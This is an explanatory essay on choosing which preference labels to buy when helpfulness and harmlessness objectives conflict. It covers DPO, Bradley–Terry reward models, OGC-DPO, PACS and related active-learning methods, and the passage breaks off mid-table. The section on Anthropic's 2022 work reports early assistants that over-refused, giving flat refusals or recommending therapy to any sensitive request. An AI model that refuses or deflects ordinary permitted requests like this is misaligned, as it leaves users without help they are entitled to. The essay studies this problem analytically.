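# Using conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness training signals to decide where alignment data is needed

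## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the cost of preference labels

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, but not to answer questions properly or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore add a second stage, alignment training. Much of what they want from the model falls under helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness means doing what the user needs. Harmlessness means not assisting people with harmful aims and not producing abusive text.

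A single answer is often both helpful and harmless. The two goals conflict on requests such as a plan for a bank robbery, where a more helpful answer is more harmful. At the other extreme, an assistant that answers "I don't know" to everything is harmless but useless. Developers teach both goals with judgments that they buy from people or generate with other models, and they can't get a judgment on everything. Researchers disagree about whether developers should spend their money on the cases where the two goals conflict.

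### From a label to a trained model

Each item in this data is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is better under a stated objective. Comparisons are popular because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

The label is only relative, though, so a worker can mark one response as safer even when neither is safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini rated 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe in a sample of PKU-SafeRLHF, the public dataset that Ji, Hong and colleagues released in 2024.

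To turn labels into something a computer can optimise, researchers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response to a prompt has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

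A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores from labelled pairs. Training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is large whenever the network scores the loser well above the winner. After training, the network can score responses that nobody has read.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model, which is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy produces a response (a rollout), the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm aims to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those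 of a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is the starting copy π₀ with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solve that for r, and the reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels, and the loss for one pair is

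−log σ( β log[π(winner) / π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π₀(loser)] )

A training step on this loss makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The worse the policy currently orders the two responses, the more weight the pair gets. If the policy already favours the winner by a wide margin, the label barely changes it, and the developer has paid for a label that is almost useless. This is why developers want to choose labels carefully.

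### What a second objective does to the bill

Active learning means choosing which data to label. An algorithm ranks unlabelled candidates by a formula, called the acquisition rule, and sends the top-ranked ones to an oracle, which supplies the labels. In experiments, the oracle is often a strong reward model used in place of people. Some acquisition rules favour candidates for which the model's predictions are uncertain, while others favour those likely to change the model most or those unlike anything in the labelled set.

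Data valuation estimates how much each example in an already labeled dataset helped or harmed a chosen measure of the trained model, such as its accuracy on a safety test. Active learning, by contrast, has to predict a label's value before anyone has seen the label. Because data valuation needs labels that have already been paid for, its findings can only guide which labels to buy next.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, estimates that one piece of human preference data costs roughly $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A judgment from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At $1 a label, labeling 10,000 pairs costs $10,000 for helpfulness alone, $20,000 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and $50,000 for five objectives.

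*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this linear growth. It treats each combination of a response pair and an objective as a separate question that uses one unit of the labeling budget. In each round of its experiments, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 pairs. That gives 6,000 possible questions with two objectives and 15,000 with five, so the budget of 300 labels per round covers 5% of the questions in the first case and 2% in the second.

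The doubling is probably an overestimate for human labellers. Someone who has read two long responses to judge which is more helpful has already done most of the reading needed to judge which is safer. Vu and colleagues concede that if one annotation returned all the labels, it would make more sense to budget by pairs. A developer could also ask for an overall verdict, but in *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked the two questions separately because the tension between the goals confused their workers.

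### How Anthropic traced a conflict to its data collection

An earlier case shows how a conflict seen in training can expose a gap in the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained some of its early assistants. Crowdworkers chatted with models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and saw two candidate replies at every turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with whatever they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. The conversation then continued from the reply they picked.

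The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets were separate and grew unevenly, and almost all the harmlessness data came from red teaming the project's weakest models. The team gathered 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons from its first models. A second batch, which used an early reward model to select better replies, added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. A third batch, from RLHF-trained models that the team updated roughly every week, added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming comparisons.

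Early in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To find out why, the researchers separated the reward model's scores by type of prompt, tracked them through training, and compared them with the scores of replies in the human-labelled data. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's scores had risen into the upper tail of the data, where examples were scarce. On helpfulness prompts, they were still well inside the normal range. The team concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

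They begin their explanation by noting that being harmless takes much less skill than being helpful. A policy can earn a very good score on a red-teaming prompt just by recognising that the request is harmful and replying with something like "I can't answer that". More harmlessness data of the same kind would therefore have done little good, because if a flat refusal counts as the least harmful reply available, the policy learns it quickly and has no better reply to learn.

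The researchers wanted the data to include replies from a "hostage negotiator", their nickname for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. Their collection rule kept such replies out. Workers always picked the worse reply, which steered the conversation somewhere worse, so the data showed what to avoid but, beyond the first turn, contained no examples of sophisticated answers to harmful queries.

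Bai and colleagues say they partly resolved the problem by putting a larger share of helpfulness prompts into the reinforcement learning stage. For the longer term, they planned to collect harmlessness data in which workers choose the best reply. But in early trials, some workers got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and pick the least harmful reply at the same time, which led to errors in the data.

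The same paper measures the tension more directly by training reward models on mixtures running from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with the total held at 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on one objective alone scored far below the 50% expected from chance on the other, so it had learned a rule that was backwards for that objective. Training on both kinds of data fixed this. Larger models were also less affected by uneven weighting. A tenfold weight on the harmlessness loss lowered the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but lowered the 52-billion-parameter model's by only 1.5%. Some of the apparent conflict may come from small models being unable to tell a harmful request from an ordinary one.

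The diagnosis is specific and plausible, but Bai and colleagues did not run the experiment that would confirm it, which would change only the picking rule and keep the same pipeline and budget. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a somewhat different explanation in *Constitutional AI*, writing that workers had rewarded evasiveness. In the new work, people still supplied the helpfulness labels, but a model supplied the harmlessness labels by comparing replies against a short list of written principles. The researchers also told the evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The resulting assistants were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Because several things had changed at once, the improvement doesn't show whether the conflict came from missing examples, a badly framed instruction or some other cause.

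The Anthropic team identified a type of answer that the dataset lacked by comparing averages over whole classes of prompts, reading the outputs, and considering how the data had been produced. They did not compute a conflict score for each prompt and buy labels for the highest-scoring ones. Several later methods do roughly that, so the 2022 case is encouraging for them but provides little evidence that they work.

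### When a pair conflicts

No comparison in Anthropic's dataset has both a helpfulness and a harmlessness label, so *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes the conflict between the two objectives as distributional, meaning that the two subsets reward different behaviour on different conversations. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels on the same pairs, so one can check whether the objectives disagree on a single pair.

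In one borderline request from the experiments of Vu and colleagues, a user asks how to psychologically manipulate people into doing what the user wants. Small language models trained in three different ways produced the replies below. Public reward models scored the replies, and higher scores mean more helpful or safer.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: declines, then offers advice on empathy, active listening and communication | 6.97 | 17.88 |
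| B: declines and calls manipulation a violation of people's autonomy | −6.06 | 19.00 |
| C: declines and warns that manipulation can damage relationships | −6.28 | 16.62 |

Response A scores 13.03 points higher than B on helpfulness, but B scores 1.12 points higher on harmlessness, so the pair conflicts. A and C do not conflict, because A scores higher on both helpfulness (by 13.25) and harmlessness (by 1.26). Yet B and C are both bare refusals that most readers would struggle to rank. Conflict is a property of a pair of responses, so calling a *prompt* conflicting requires a further rule for getting from pairs to prompts.

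Labels also add noise, because the oracle in these experiments draws each one at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The helpfulness label will almost always favor A over B, but with a harmlessness gap of 1.12, the harmlessness label favors B only about 75% of the time. In the other quarter of cases the two labels agree, which hides the conflict. For A and C, the labels would conflict about 22% of the time even though the two objectives agree. When one of the gaps is small, a single label per objective doesn't detect conflict reliably.

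The sign of the gap also doesn't show how large it is. In another case from Vu and colleagues, a user asks for a senator's home address. One reply gives a purported address and the other declines. The reply with the address scores 10.09 higher on helpfulness and 45.38 lower on harmlessness, which is a real trade-off with an obvious right answer. Two refusals to the same request, with identical endings, also count as a conflicting pair, with gaps of 0.25 and 2.69, though labelling that pair seems unlikely to teach anyone anything.

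Suppose DPO trains on A and B with both labels, and let q be the probability that the policy currently gives to A being the better reply. The gradient from the helpfulness label is (q − 1) times a certain direction in the model's parameters, and the gradient from the harmlessness label is q times the same direction. Since q − 1 is negative and q is positive, the two gradients point in opposite directions. With equal weights, they sum to (2q − 1) times that direction. This sum is zero when q is one half, and at any other value it moves q back towards one half. The policy therefore learns to have no preference between A and B, even though A is much more useful and only slightly less safe.

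### Kinds of measured conflict

Researchers use "conflict" and "disagreement" for several different things they measure, and evidence about one often does not apply to another.

- A conflicting pair is a pair of responses on which two objectives prefer different responses; Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that 53.83% of the pairs in BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, conflict on helpfulness and harmlessness.
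- Gradient conflict is a negative cosine between the parameter updates that two objectives call for, which means that a small step along one update sets the other objective back.
- Policy–reward conflict is a response that the policy finds likely and the reward model scores low, or the reverse.
- Ensemble disagreement is the spread of scores that several reward models for the same objective give one response, and the original version of RLHF used it to choose comparisons for people to judge, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) recounts.
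- Annotator disagreement means different labels from different people, or from one person on two occasions, for the same pair and objective; *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found it in about 39% of the pairs in one human-labelled dataset and 24% in another.

More labels should reduce ensemble disagreement, because it mostly reflects what the reward models have not yet learned. A conflicting pair can still conflict even with perfect labels. Annotator disagreement may shrink with clearer instructions, or it may reflect differences in what people want.

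The same kind of conflict can look rare or common depending on how it is measured. Li and colleagues found that 11.86% of pairs in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, conflicted with three objectives and 17.94% with five. Vu and colleagues also used five HelpSteer objectives and found conflicts in 58% to 80% of the pairs their method selected. Their pairs came from newly generated responses, and they counted any two reward-model gaps with opposite signs as a conflict, however small the gaps were.

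### Five views

Vu and colleagues treat conflict between the objectives as a reason to buy labels. When the objectives conflict on a pair, the policy can't agree with both, so it should learn something from at least one of the two labels. It has nothing left to learn from a pair on which it already agrees with both objectives.

Others would have people review the responses on which the policy and its reward model disagree. Either the policy has learned a bad behavior or the reward model has mis-scored the response, and a person who reads the response can often tell which.

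Li and colleagues see conflicting pairs mainly as harmful. Opposite labels pull training in opposite directions, and in their experiments models got worse on both objectives as the share of conflicting pairs rose. Other researchers filter such pairs out. Li and colleagues think conflicts are too common for that, so they have the model write a third response that beats both originals on every objective.

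A fourth group changes the training algorithm rather than the data. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the gradients of the different objectives in a way that limits how much improving one can worsen another. The method needs no new labels, and the paper proves that it converges to Pareto-critical points, where no small update to the model improves every objective at once.

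Finally, selection may not be worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with an active learning rule based on the model's uncertainty. The rule brought negligible gains in how often a judge preferred the trained model, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. This is a reason for caution about selection in general, but the rule did not look for conflict between objectives, so it remains open whether selecting by conflict would do better.

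These views differ on whether a measured conflict predicts the value of the next label. If a developer has one more dollar to spend, will labelling a conflicting pair improve the trained model more, across both objectives, than labelling a pair drawn at random? Those who buy labels at points of conflict have to answer yes. Advocates of filtering expect such a label to do harm unless somebody rewrites the pair first. Those who work on the optimiser think the existing labels may be good enough once training stops setting them against each other. Defenders of random sampling can accept that conflict has some predictive value, as long as it is too little to justify the cost of making the prediction.

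## The case for buying labels where the two objectives disagree

Vu and colleagues give the fullest argument for buying the next label for a pair of responses on which the two objectives disagree. Their method, OGC-DPO (Objective-conditioned Gradient Coverage DPO), lets a developer pay to learn which of the two responses is safer without also asking which is more helpful.

Some evidence suggests that it is worth asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Ji and colleagues trained three small Alpaca models on overall verdicts that weighed both goals, then trained them again on separate labels for each goal. The second model beat its original version 84.3% of the time on helpfulness and 88.6% on harmlessness with overall verdicts, compared with 87.4% and 94.0% with separate labels. The other two models also did better on both measures with separate labels. However, the training algorithm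 changed too, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

### How OGC-DPO chooses a label

Each round starts with the 3,000 pairs the current policy has just written. For every pair, OGC-DPO computes q, the probability the policy assigns to the first response being better. The same quantity appears in the DPO loss.

The method also needs to estimate what the label would be. For each objective, it adds a small set of weights to a frozen language model and trains them with DPO on the labels already bought for that objective. The resulting estimator returns p, the estimated probability that the oracle would prefer the first response.

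As before, the label's gradient is (q − 1)h if the first response wins and qh if the second does, where h is a direction in the policy's parameters. Nobody knows the label yet, so OGC-DPO averages over the two possibilities:

p(q − 1)h + (1 − p)qh = (q − p)h

The residual is q − p. Suppose the first response is a detailed answer to a risky question and the second is a refusal. The policy favors the detailed answer, with q = 0.8. The helpfulness estimator returns p = 0.9 and the harmlessness estimator returns p = 0.1, so the residual is 0.1 in size for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness. OGC-DPO buys the harmlessness label because it would probably correct the policy, whereas a helpfulness label would probably confirm what the policy already does.

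Ranking by residual alone could fill the whole budget with near-copies of one pair, so the method also tracks which directions it has already paid for. The direction h has one entry for every trainable weight, which is too many to store for thousands of pairs. OGC-DPO multiplies h by a fixed random matrix, which leaves 4,096 numbers, and rescales the result to length one so that the length of a response doesn't affect its score. Call the rescaled direction φ. Each objective has its own coverage matrix V, which starts as the identity matrix and grows by (q − p)²φφᵀ with every label bought for that objective. The score of a question is

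|q − p| × √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

Before any purchases the second factor is 1, so the example pair scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness. Once the developer has bought the harmlessness label, an identical pair would score 0.57 for harmlessness and still 0.1 for helpfulness, because only the harmlessness matrix has changed. The algorithm takes the highest-scoring question, updates that objective's matrix and repeats until it has chosen 300 questions. Repeated purchases lower the score fairly slowly, and the harmlessness score in this example would fall below 0.1 only after 98 purchases of identical pairs.

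Vu and colleagues prove that picking one question at a time in this way achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain in coverage. They note that this bound applies to directions in parameter space and does not guarantee that the trained policy will be good.

The developer then buys the chosen labels and trains the policy on them, using Chen and colleagues' gradient-combining method to reconcile the objectives.

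Scores can't guide the first round, because they are all zero. The policy is still identical to its starting copy, so q is 0.5 for every pair, and an untrained estimator also returns 0.5. OGC-DPO therefore collects the first 300 labels at random, split evenly between the objectives, and uses them to train the estimators. Each estimator starts with 150 labels when there are two objectives and 60 when there are five. When Vu and colleagues skipped this early training for one of their models, average reward was lower in every round on all three datasets.

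### Why conflicting pairs score highly

Conflicting pairs tend to score high, even though the score doesn't measure conflict directly, because a single policy can't match two estimators that return different numbers. If the estimators return p₁ for helpfulness and p₂ for harmlessness, and the policy's value is q, then the distances from q to p₁ and p₂ add up to at least |p₁ − p₂|, so the larger distance is at least half of that gap.

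With estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger residual is at least 0.4. It reaches that minimum at q = 0.5, where the policy has no preference between the responses and both residuals are 0.4. If both estimates are 0.9, the policy can move to q = 0.9, where both residuals are zero and neither objective provides further training signal on that pair.

Vu and colleagues conclude that filtering out conflicts removes exactly the pairs on which the policy is sure to receive a non-zero expected update. That is too strong, because the bound depends on the gap between the two estimates, not on whether they fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Estimates of 0.99 and 0.55 both favour the first response but guarantee a residual of at least 0.22, while estimates of 0.55 and 0.45 conflict but guarantee only 0.05. The score measures the difference in how strongly the two objectives favour a response, and conflict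 is only the most obvious form of that difference.

In the same algebra, the direction h depends on the policy and the two responses but not on the objective. On a single pair, the two objectives' gradients therefore lie on one line, and the cosine between them can only be 1 or −1. Once both labels are known, the cosine is −1 exactly when they differ, so comparing the labels detects the conflict with less compute than calculating gradients. Gradient conflict adds information beyond the labels only when the gradients come from different pairs, as they do in a training batch.

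Before the labels arrive, expected gradients can be misleading about whether the objectives conflict. Take the estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 again, but suppose the policy strongly favors the detailed answer, at q = 0.95. The residuals are 0.05 and 0.85, both positive, so both objectives push the policy in the same direction even though they favor different responses. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, both objectives favor the same response, but they push a policy at q = 0.8 in opposite directions. OGC-DPO ignores these signs, since a residual of −0.4 scores the same as one of 0.4. A developer who wanted to target cases where the objectives push in opposite directions would have to add a term for them.

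### The two rival rules

Vu and colleagues compared OGC-DPO with random choice and with two earlier methods, neither of which distinguishes between objectives.

The second factor in the OGC-DPO score comes from *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma et al., 2025), which chooses the pair whose gradient direction least resembles those already labelled and keeps one coverage matrix for all labels. The rule has no residual, so it can select a pair the policy already gets right if the gradient direction is new. Lin and colleagues tested it with a single objective on summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions, with reward models again providing the labels. With 50 labels bought per round, it led to higher average rewards than random choice and two other rules. They note in a footnote that selection methods tend to perform alike on very noisy data and on larger models.

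They also ran an experiment that supports including the policy's own preference in the score. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B separately on two datasets, then trained each of the resulting models on three sets of preference pairs. One set gave the best win rate for one model and the worst for the other. If that is typical, nobody can rank pairs by usefulness without knowing which model will be trained on them.

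APO, the other rival, measures novelty in the model's internal features instead of its gradients. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, motivate it by proving that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. In their example, all but one of a large set of prompts provide the same information. If the budget is far smaller than the set, a random sample will almost certainly miss the odd prompt, and the reward model can rank that prompt's responses in the wrong order. If the reward is a linear function of the features, the worst error under APO shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels.

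This is a good argument for selection when rare prompts matter, as they do in safety. The experiments are less persuasive. Policies trained on APO's choices beat policies trained on random choices by 60 to 40 on both GPT-2 and Gemma-2B. But for the Gemma test, Das and colleagues built a pool of 8,000 pairs, 4,500 of which had responses that the oracle scored within a point of each other. They say random sampling is more likely to do harm in such a setting.

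### What 1,800 labels bought

Vu and colleagues trained three models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, on prompts from three datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF has two objectives, UltraFeedback has four (instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness) and HelpSteer has five. Every method got six rounds of 300 labels. Public reward models supplied the labels and also scored the trained policies on new prompts.

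The clearest results come from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each cell below shows the average reward over the two objectives, followed by the reward on the objective that scored lower.

| Model | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 / 5.43 | 8.56 / 1.58 | 8.61 / 1.96 | 10.72 / 6.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 / 3.79 | 5.46 / 1.34 | 7.87 / 5.30 | 8.71 / 7.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 / 8.54 | 9.31 / 8.42 | 8.98 / 7.64 | 9.66 / 9.13 |

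OGC-DPO came first on both measures for all three models. The gains on the weaker objective are mostly larger than the gains on the average, as one would hope from a method that directs labels to whichever objective the policy is doing worse on. On Qwen, ActiveDPO and APO made the policy safer but less helpful, while OGC-DPO improved both. When GPT-4o compared each trained policy with its starting point, OGC-DPO also had the highest win rates, from 59.3% for Gemma to 76.4% for Llama.

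Random choice beat both ActiveDPO and APO on average reward for every model tested, perhaps partly because of how the experiment counted labels. ActiveDPO and APO bought every label for each pair they selected, so their 300 labels covered 150 pairs, while random choice and OGC-DPO could spread theirs over as many as 300. Many of the labels ActiveDPO and APO bought were probably opposites that largely cancelled out. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that chose pairs at random and bought both labels, which would have shown how much this mattered.

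Random choice is therefore the fairer comparison. OGC-DPO beat it in average reward by 1.35 for Qwen, 0.44 for Llama and 0.24 for Gemma, but some of that lead could come from longer training. The number of training steps depends on whichever objective received the most labels, so a split of 150 and 150 gives 57 steps per round, while a split of 250 and 50 gives 96. Random choice splits its labels almost evenly, but OGC-DPO can split them unevenly. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that uneven allocations can change the amount of training.

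On the other two datasets, OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all six settings, but its lead over the best alternative was only 0.05 to 0.24 on scores of around 70 to 80. In four of the six, the lead was no larger than OGC-DPO's reported standard deviation. That standard deviation is across three evaluation seeds, so it reflects variation from testing a policy, not from retraining it on freshly drawn labels. OGC-DPO is unlikely to have had the highest average in all nine settings across the three datasets by luck alone, but the size of its benefit outside PKU-SafeRLHF is very uncertain.

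The labels may explain why. The reward model for UltraFeedback and HelpSteer gives scores mostly between 0 and 1, which Vu and colleagues multiply by 100 for display. According to their appendix, the oracle draws its labels from the raw scores. One UltraFeedback prompt asks which is clothing, a banana or a cabbage. A reply that says neither is clothing has a displayed truthfulness score of 88, and a reply that says a banana is clothing has a score of 21. The raw gap is 0.67, so the oracle would pick the true answer as more truthful only 66% of the time. In a HelpSteer example, the displayed helpfulness scores of two replies differ by 1.95 points, and the oracle would pick the better reply 50.5% of the time.

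No selection rule can gain much from labels this close to random. The theory also guarantees little here, because an accurate estimator would return about 0.5 for most questions, and the guaranteed residual on a conflicting pair would be close to zero. OGC-DPO would then mostly select the pairs on which the policy had moved furthest from indifference, regardless of which responses the objectives favored. The raw gaps on PKU-SafeRLHF are often several points, so its labels are much more reliable, and it is really the only one of the three datasets that tests the idea.

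### What happens without conflicting pairs

Vu and colleagues tested whether conflicting pairs helped by rerunning OGC-DPO without them and filling the budget with other pairs. Average reward fell in all nine settings, and it fell most on PKU-SafeRLHF for Qwen and Llama. This is decent evidence against filtering out every conflicting pair.

It is weaker evidence for seeking such pairs out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, 50% to 60% of the pairs OGC-DPO selected were conflicting. Barring them forces the method to replace about half of its top choices with lower-scoring pairs, which would probably hurt performance somewhat whether or not the barred pairs conflicted. A better control would bar an equal number of high-scoring pairs that don't conflict.

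The 50% to 60% figure is also hard to interpret on its own. If the selection rule favors conflicting pairs, they should be more common among the selected pairs than among the 3,000 candidates, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports that baseline rate. The closest substitute is the 53.83% rate that Li and colleagues found in BeaverTails. If the rate among the PKU-SafeRLHF candidates was similar, OGC-DPO selected conflicting pairs about as often as random selection would have.

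The shares of conflicting pairs on the other datasets don't settle the question either. Conflicting pairs made up 29% to 44% of the selected pairs on UltraFeedback and more on HelpSteer, but adding objectives creates more conflicts by chance alone. Two unrelated objectives would disagree on half of all pairs, and with five, at least two would disagree on 94%.

The ablation seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that conflicting pairs make training worse. In one of their tests, a model trained on data with 90% conflicting pairs was barely better than before alignment. But they trained on the labels for both objectives on every pair, whereas OGC-DPO makes it possible to buy only the label for the objective that the policy is neglecting. One label from a conflicting pair could easily teach the policy something that the second label then undoes. Li and colleagues also found that removing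 conflicts narrowed the range of trade-offs their models could achieve, which suggests that these pairs are useful for training.

### When a large residual buys little

The argument for OGC-DPO is that a label should change the policy and therefore improve it. Vu and colleagues give examples showing that a label can change the policy without improving it. They distinguish informative conflicts, which reflect a real trade-off, from uninformative ones, and say that OGC-DPO finds the informative ones.

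In one of their uninformative conflicts, both replies simply refuse to help a user who wants to manipulate people emotionally. The first scores 1.98 higher on helpfulness and 2.62 lower on harmlessness. Accurate estimators would return 0.88 and 0.07 for this pair, which guarantees a residual of at least 0.41. In one of their informative conflicts, a user wants help with a phishing website. The first reply refuses but offers advice on collecting data legitimately, and the second only refuses. The first scores 16.87 higher on helpfulness and 6.19 lower on harmlessness, which guarantees a residual of about 0.50.

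So the residual hardly separates the uninformative pair from the informative one, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts gaps of 17 points and 2 points into fairly similar probabilities. The coverage term might separate them if the developer had already bought many labels on refusals, but it measures novelty, not usefulness. The size of the score gap would help, but OGC-DPO doesn't have access to the oracle's scores.

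Real trade-offs cause a different problem, because the developer can keep buying labels that leave the policy unchanged. Suppose the policy has settled at q = 0.5 on a pair where the estimates are 0.9 and 0.1. Both residuals are 0.4, so both labels still seem worth buying. If the developer buys them and they come out as expected, the two updates cancel. New pairs of the same kind will turn up in the next round with the same residuals. Only the coverage term discourages further purchases, and it takes 19 of them in the same direction to halve the score for one objective. Spending stops when the policy agrees with both objectives and the residuals fall to zero, which can't happen on a real trade-off.

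More labels can't settle that trade-off, because the developer has to decide how much each objective counts. The experiments give equal weight to the two scores, each measured in the units of its own reward model. In the phishing example, the refusal with advice scores higher under equal weights, but a developer who gave harmlessness more than 2.7 times the weight of helpfulness would prefer the bare refusal. OGC-DPO's higher average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF depends partly on the choice of weights, but its lead on the worse of the two objectives does not.

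The score can also be too low. It is zero when q and p are both 0.5, even though the label is then as unpredictable as possible. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that such near-ties are the most informative pairs to label. They consider a confidence interval around the score gap between two responses. If the interval lies entirely above zero, the winner is already clear and another label adds little, even if the interval is wide, whereas a narrow interval that includes zero leaves the winner in doubt. Rules such as APO use only the width, so they can select pairs whose winner is already clear.

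Whether this counts against OGC-DPO depends on why p is 0.5. The two responses may be about equally good. If the true gap were 0.1, it would take roughly 1,500 labels on that pair alone to establish which response was better, and a user would hardly notice the difference. Zhao and Jun want to rank every pair correctly, which makes more sense for a reward model than for a policy. But an estimator trained on 150 labels may also return 0.5 because its training data included nothing like the request. A label would then be very valuable, but OGC-DPO would still score it zero. A new kind of harmful request, where the policy does not yet clearly favour either response, could go unlabelled for this reason. Vu and colleagues say the accuracy of their estimators needs more study.

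Finally, OGC-DPO makes financial sense mainly when people supply the labels. With two objectives, each round requires a backward pass through the model for each of the 3,000 pairs, plus 9,000 forward passes for the estimates. Vu and colleagues consider this computation worthwhile when human annotation is the bottleneck, and at a dollar or more per judgment it may well be. If a model can supply labels for less than a cent each, all 6,000 possible labels in a round cost under $60, and there is little reason to choose among them. However, reward models supplied every label in the experiments. People make different mistakes from a reward model with random noise added, and nobody has yet shown that the gains on PKU-SafeRLHF would persist with human labels.

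## The case for asking people where the model and its reward model disagree

Vu and colleagues used reward models in place of people and treated their scores as correct. A developer running ordinary RLHF can't assume the scores are correct, because the reward model learned from a limited set of labels. The reward model may give a dangerous answer a high score because nobody labelled anything similar, and the policy will then learn to give that answer.

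*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the policy to find the reward model's mistakes. A policy has usually trained on examples of good answers before reinforcement learning starts, so the probabilities it gives to responses contain some information about their quality. Liu and colleagues would have people judge the responses on which these probabilities and the reward scores disagree most, then retrain the reward model on those judgments.

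A strong disagreement between the model and its reward model may have either of two causes. One may have learned something the other hasn't, in which case training can pass it on. Or neither may have learned what a good answer looks like, which is called shared ignorance. A developer can't tell from a conflict score which has happened, so the developer asks people about both.

Labeling these disagreements can also catch the reward model's mistakes before the policy learns them. RLHF is about to make a response more common when the reward model scores it highly but the policy rarely writes it, and to suppress a response when the policy often writes it but the reward model gives it a low score.

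### Earlier evidence from robots and chatbots

The idea of collecting labels on what the policy currently does predates this method. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) investigated why choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement often did little better than choosing them at random. In a toy task, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. Ensemble disagreement typically selected comparisons from parts of the square the agent no longer visited. Labels on those comparisons could improve the reward model overall but do little for the agent's next steps.

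Hu and colleagues instead drew comparisons at random from the agent's most recent attempts, usually the last ten. They also changed how the agent reused its experience and its labels. On six simulated locomotion tasks, the combined method outperformed two methods based on ensemble disagreement. Performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the agent's whole history.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, found a related problem in language models. They had people compare two policies' answers to 1,000 prompts. Their best reward model disagreed with the people on about 40% of the pairs, despite doing well on standard preference data. The rate barely changed when they moved from 7-billion-parameter to 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

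They then built a score called SEAM, which measures reward-model mistakes on responses of known relative quality and gives more weight to responses the policy is likely to write. Removing the worst-scoring 20% of prompts improved RLHF, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. Creating extra training data for the worst-scoring prompts worked better than creating it for random ones, and about as well as creating it for every prompt. But SEAM needs pairs in which the better response is already known, for example because GPT-4 deliberately wrote a worse one, whereas Liu and colleagues' score needs only the policy and the reward model.

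### Measuring the disagreement

For each prompt, Liu and colleagues sample several responses from the policy. Every response gets a reward r and a log-probability log π, the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the whole response. These are in different units, so each is standardised by subtracting its mean over the responses to that prompt and dividing by its standard deviation. The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) is the distance between the two standardised values:

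PACS = | (r − mean of r) / (sd of r) − (log π − mean of log π) / (sd of log π) |

Suppose a prompt has four responses, and the reward model ranks them in exactly the opposite order to the policy.

| Response | Reward | Log-probability | Standardised reward | Standardised log-probability | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −40 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 1 | −30 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0 | −20 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
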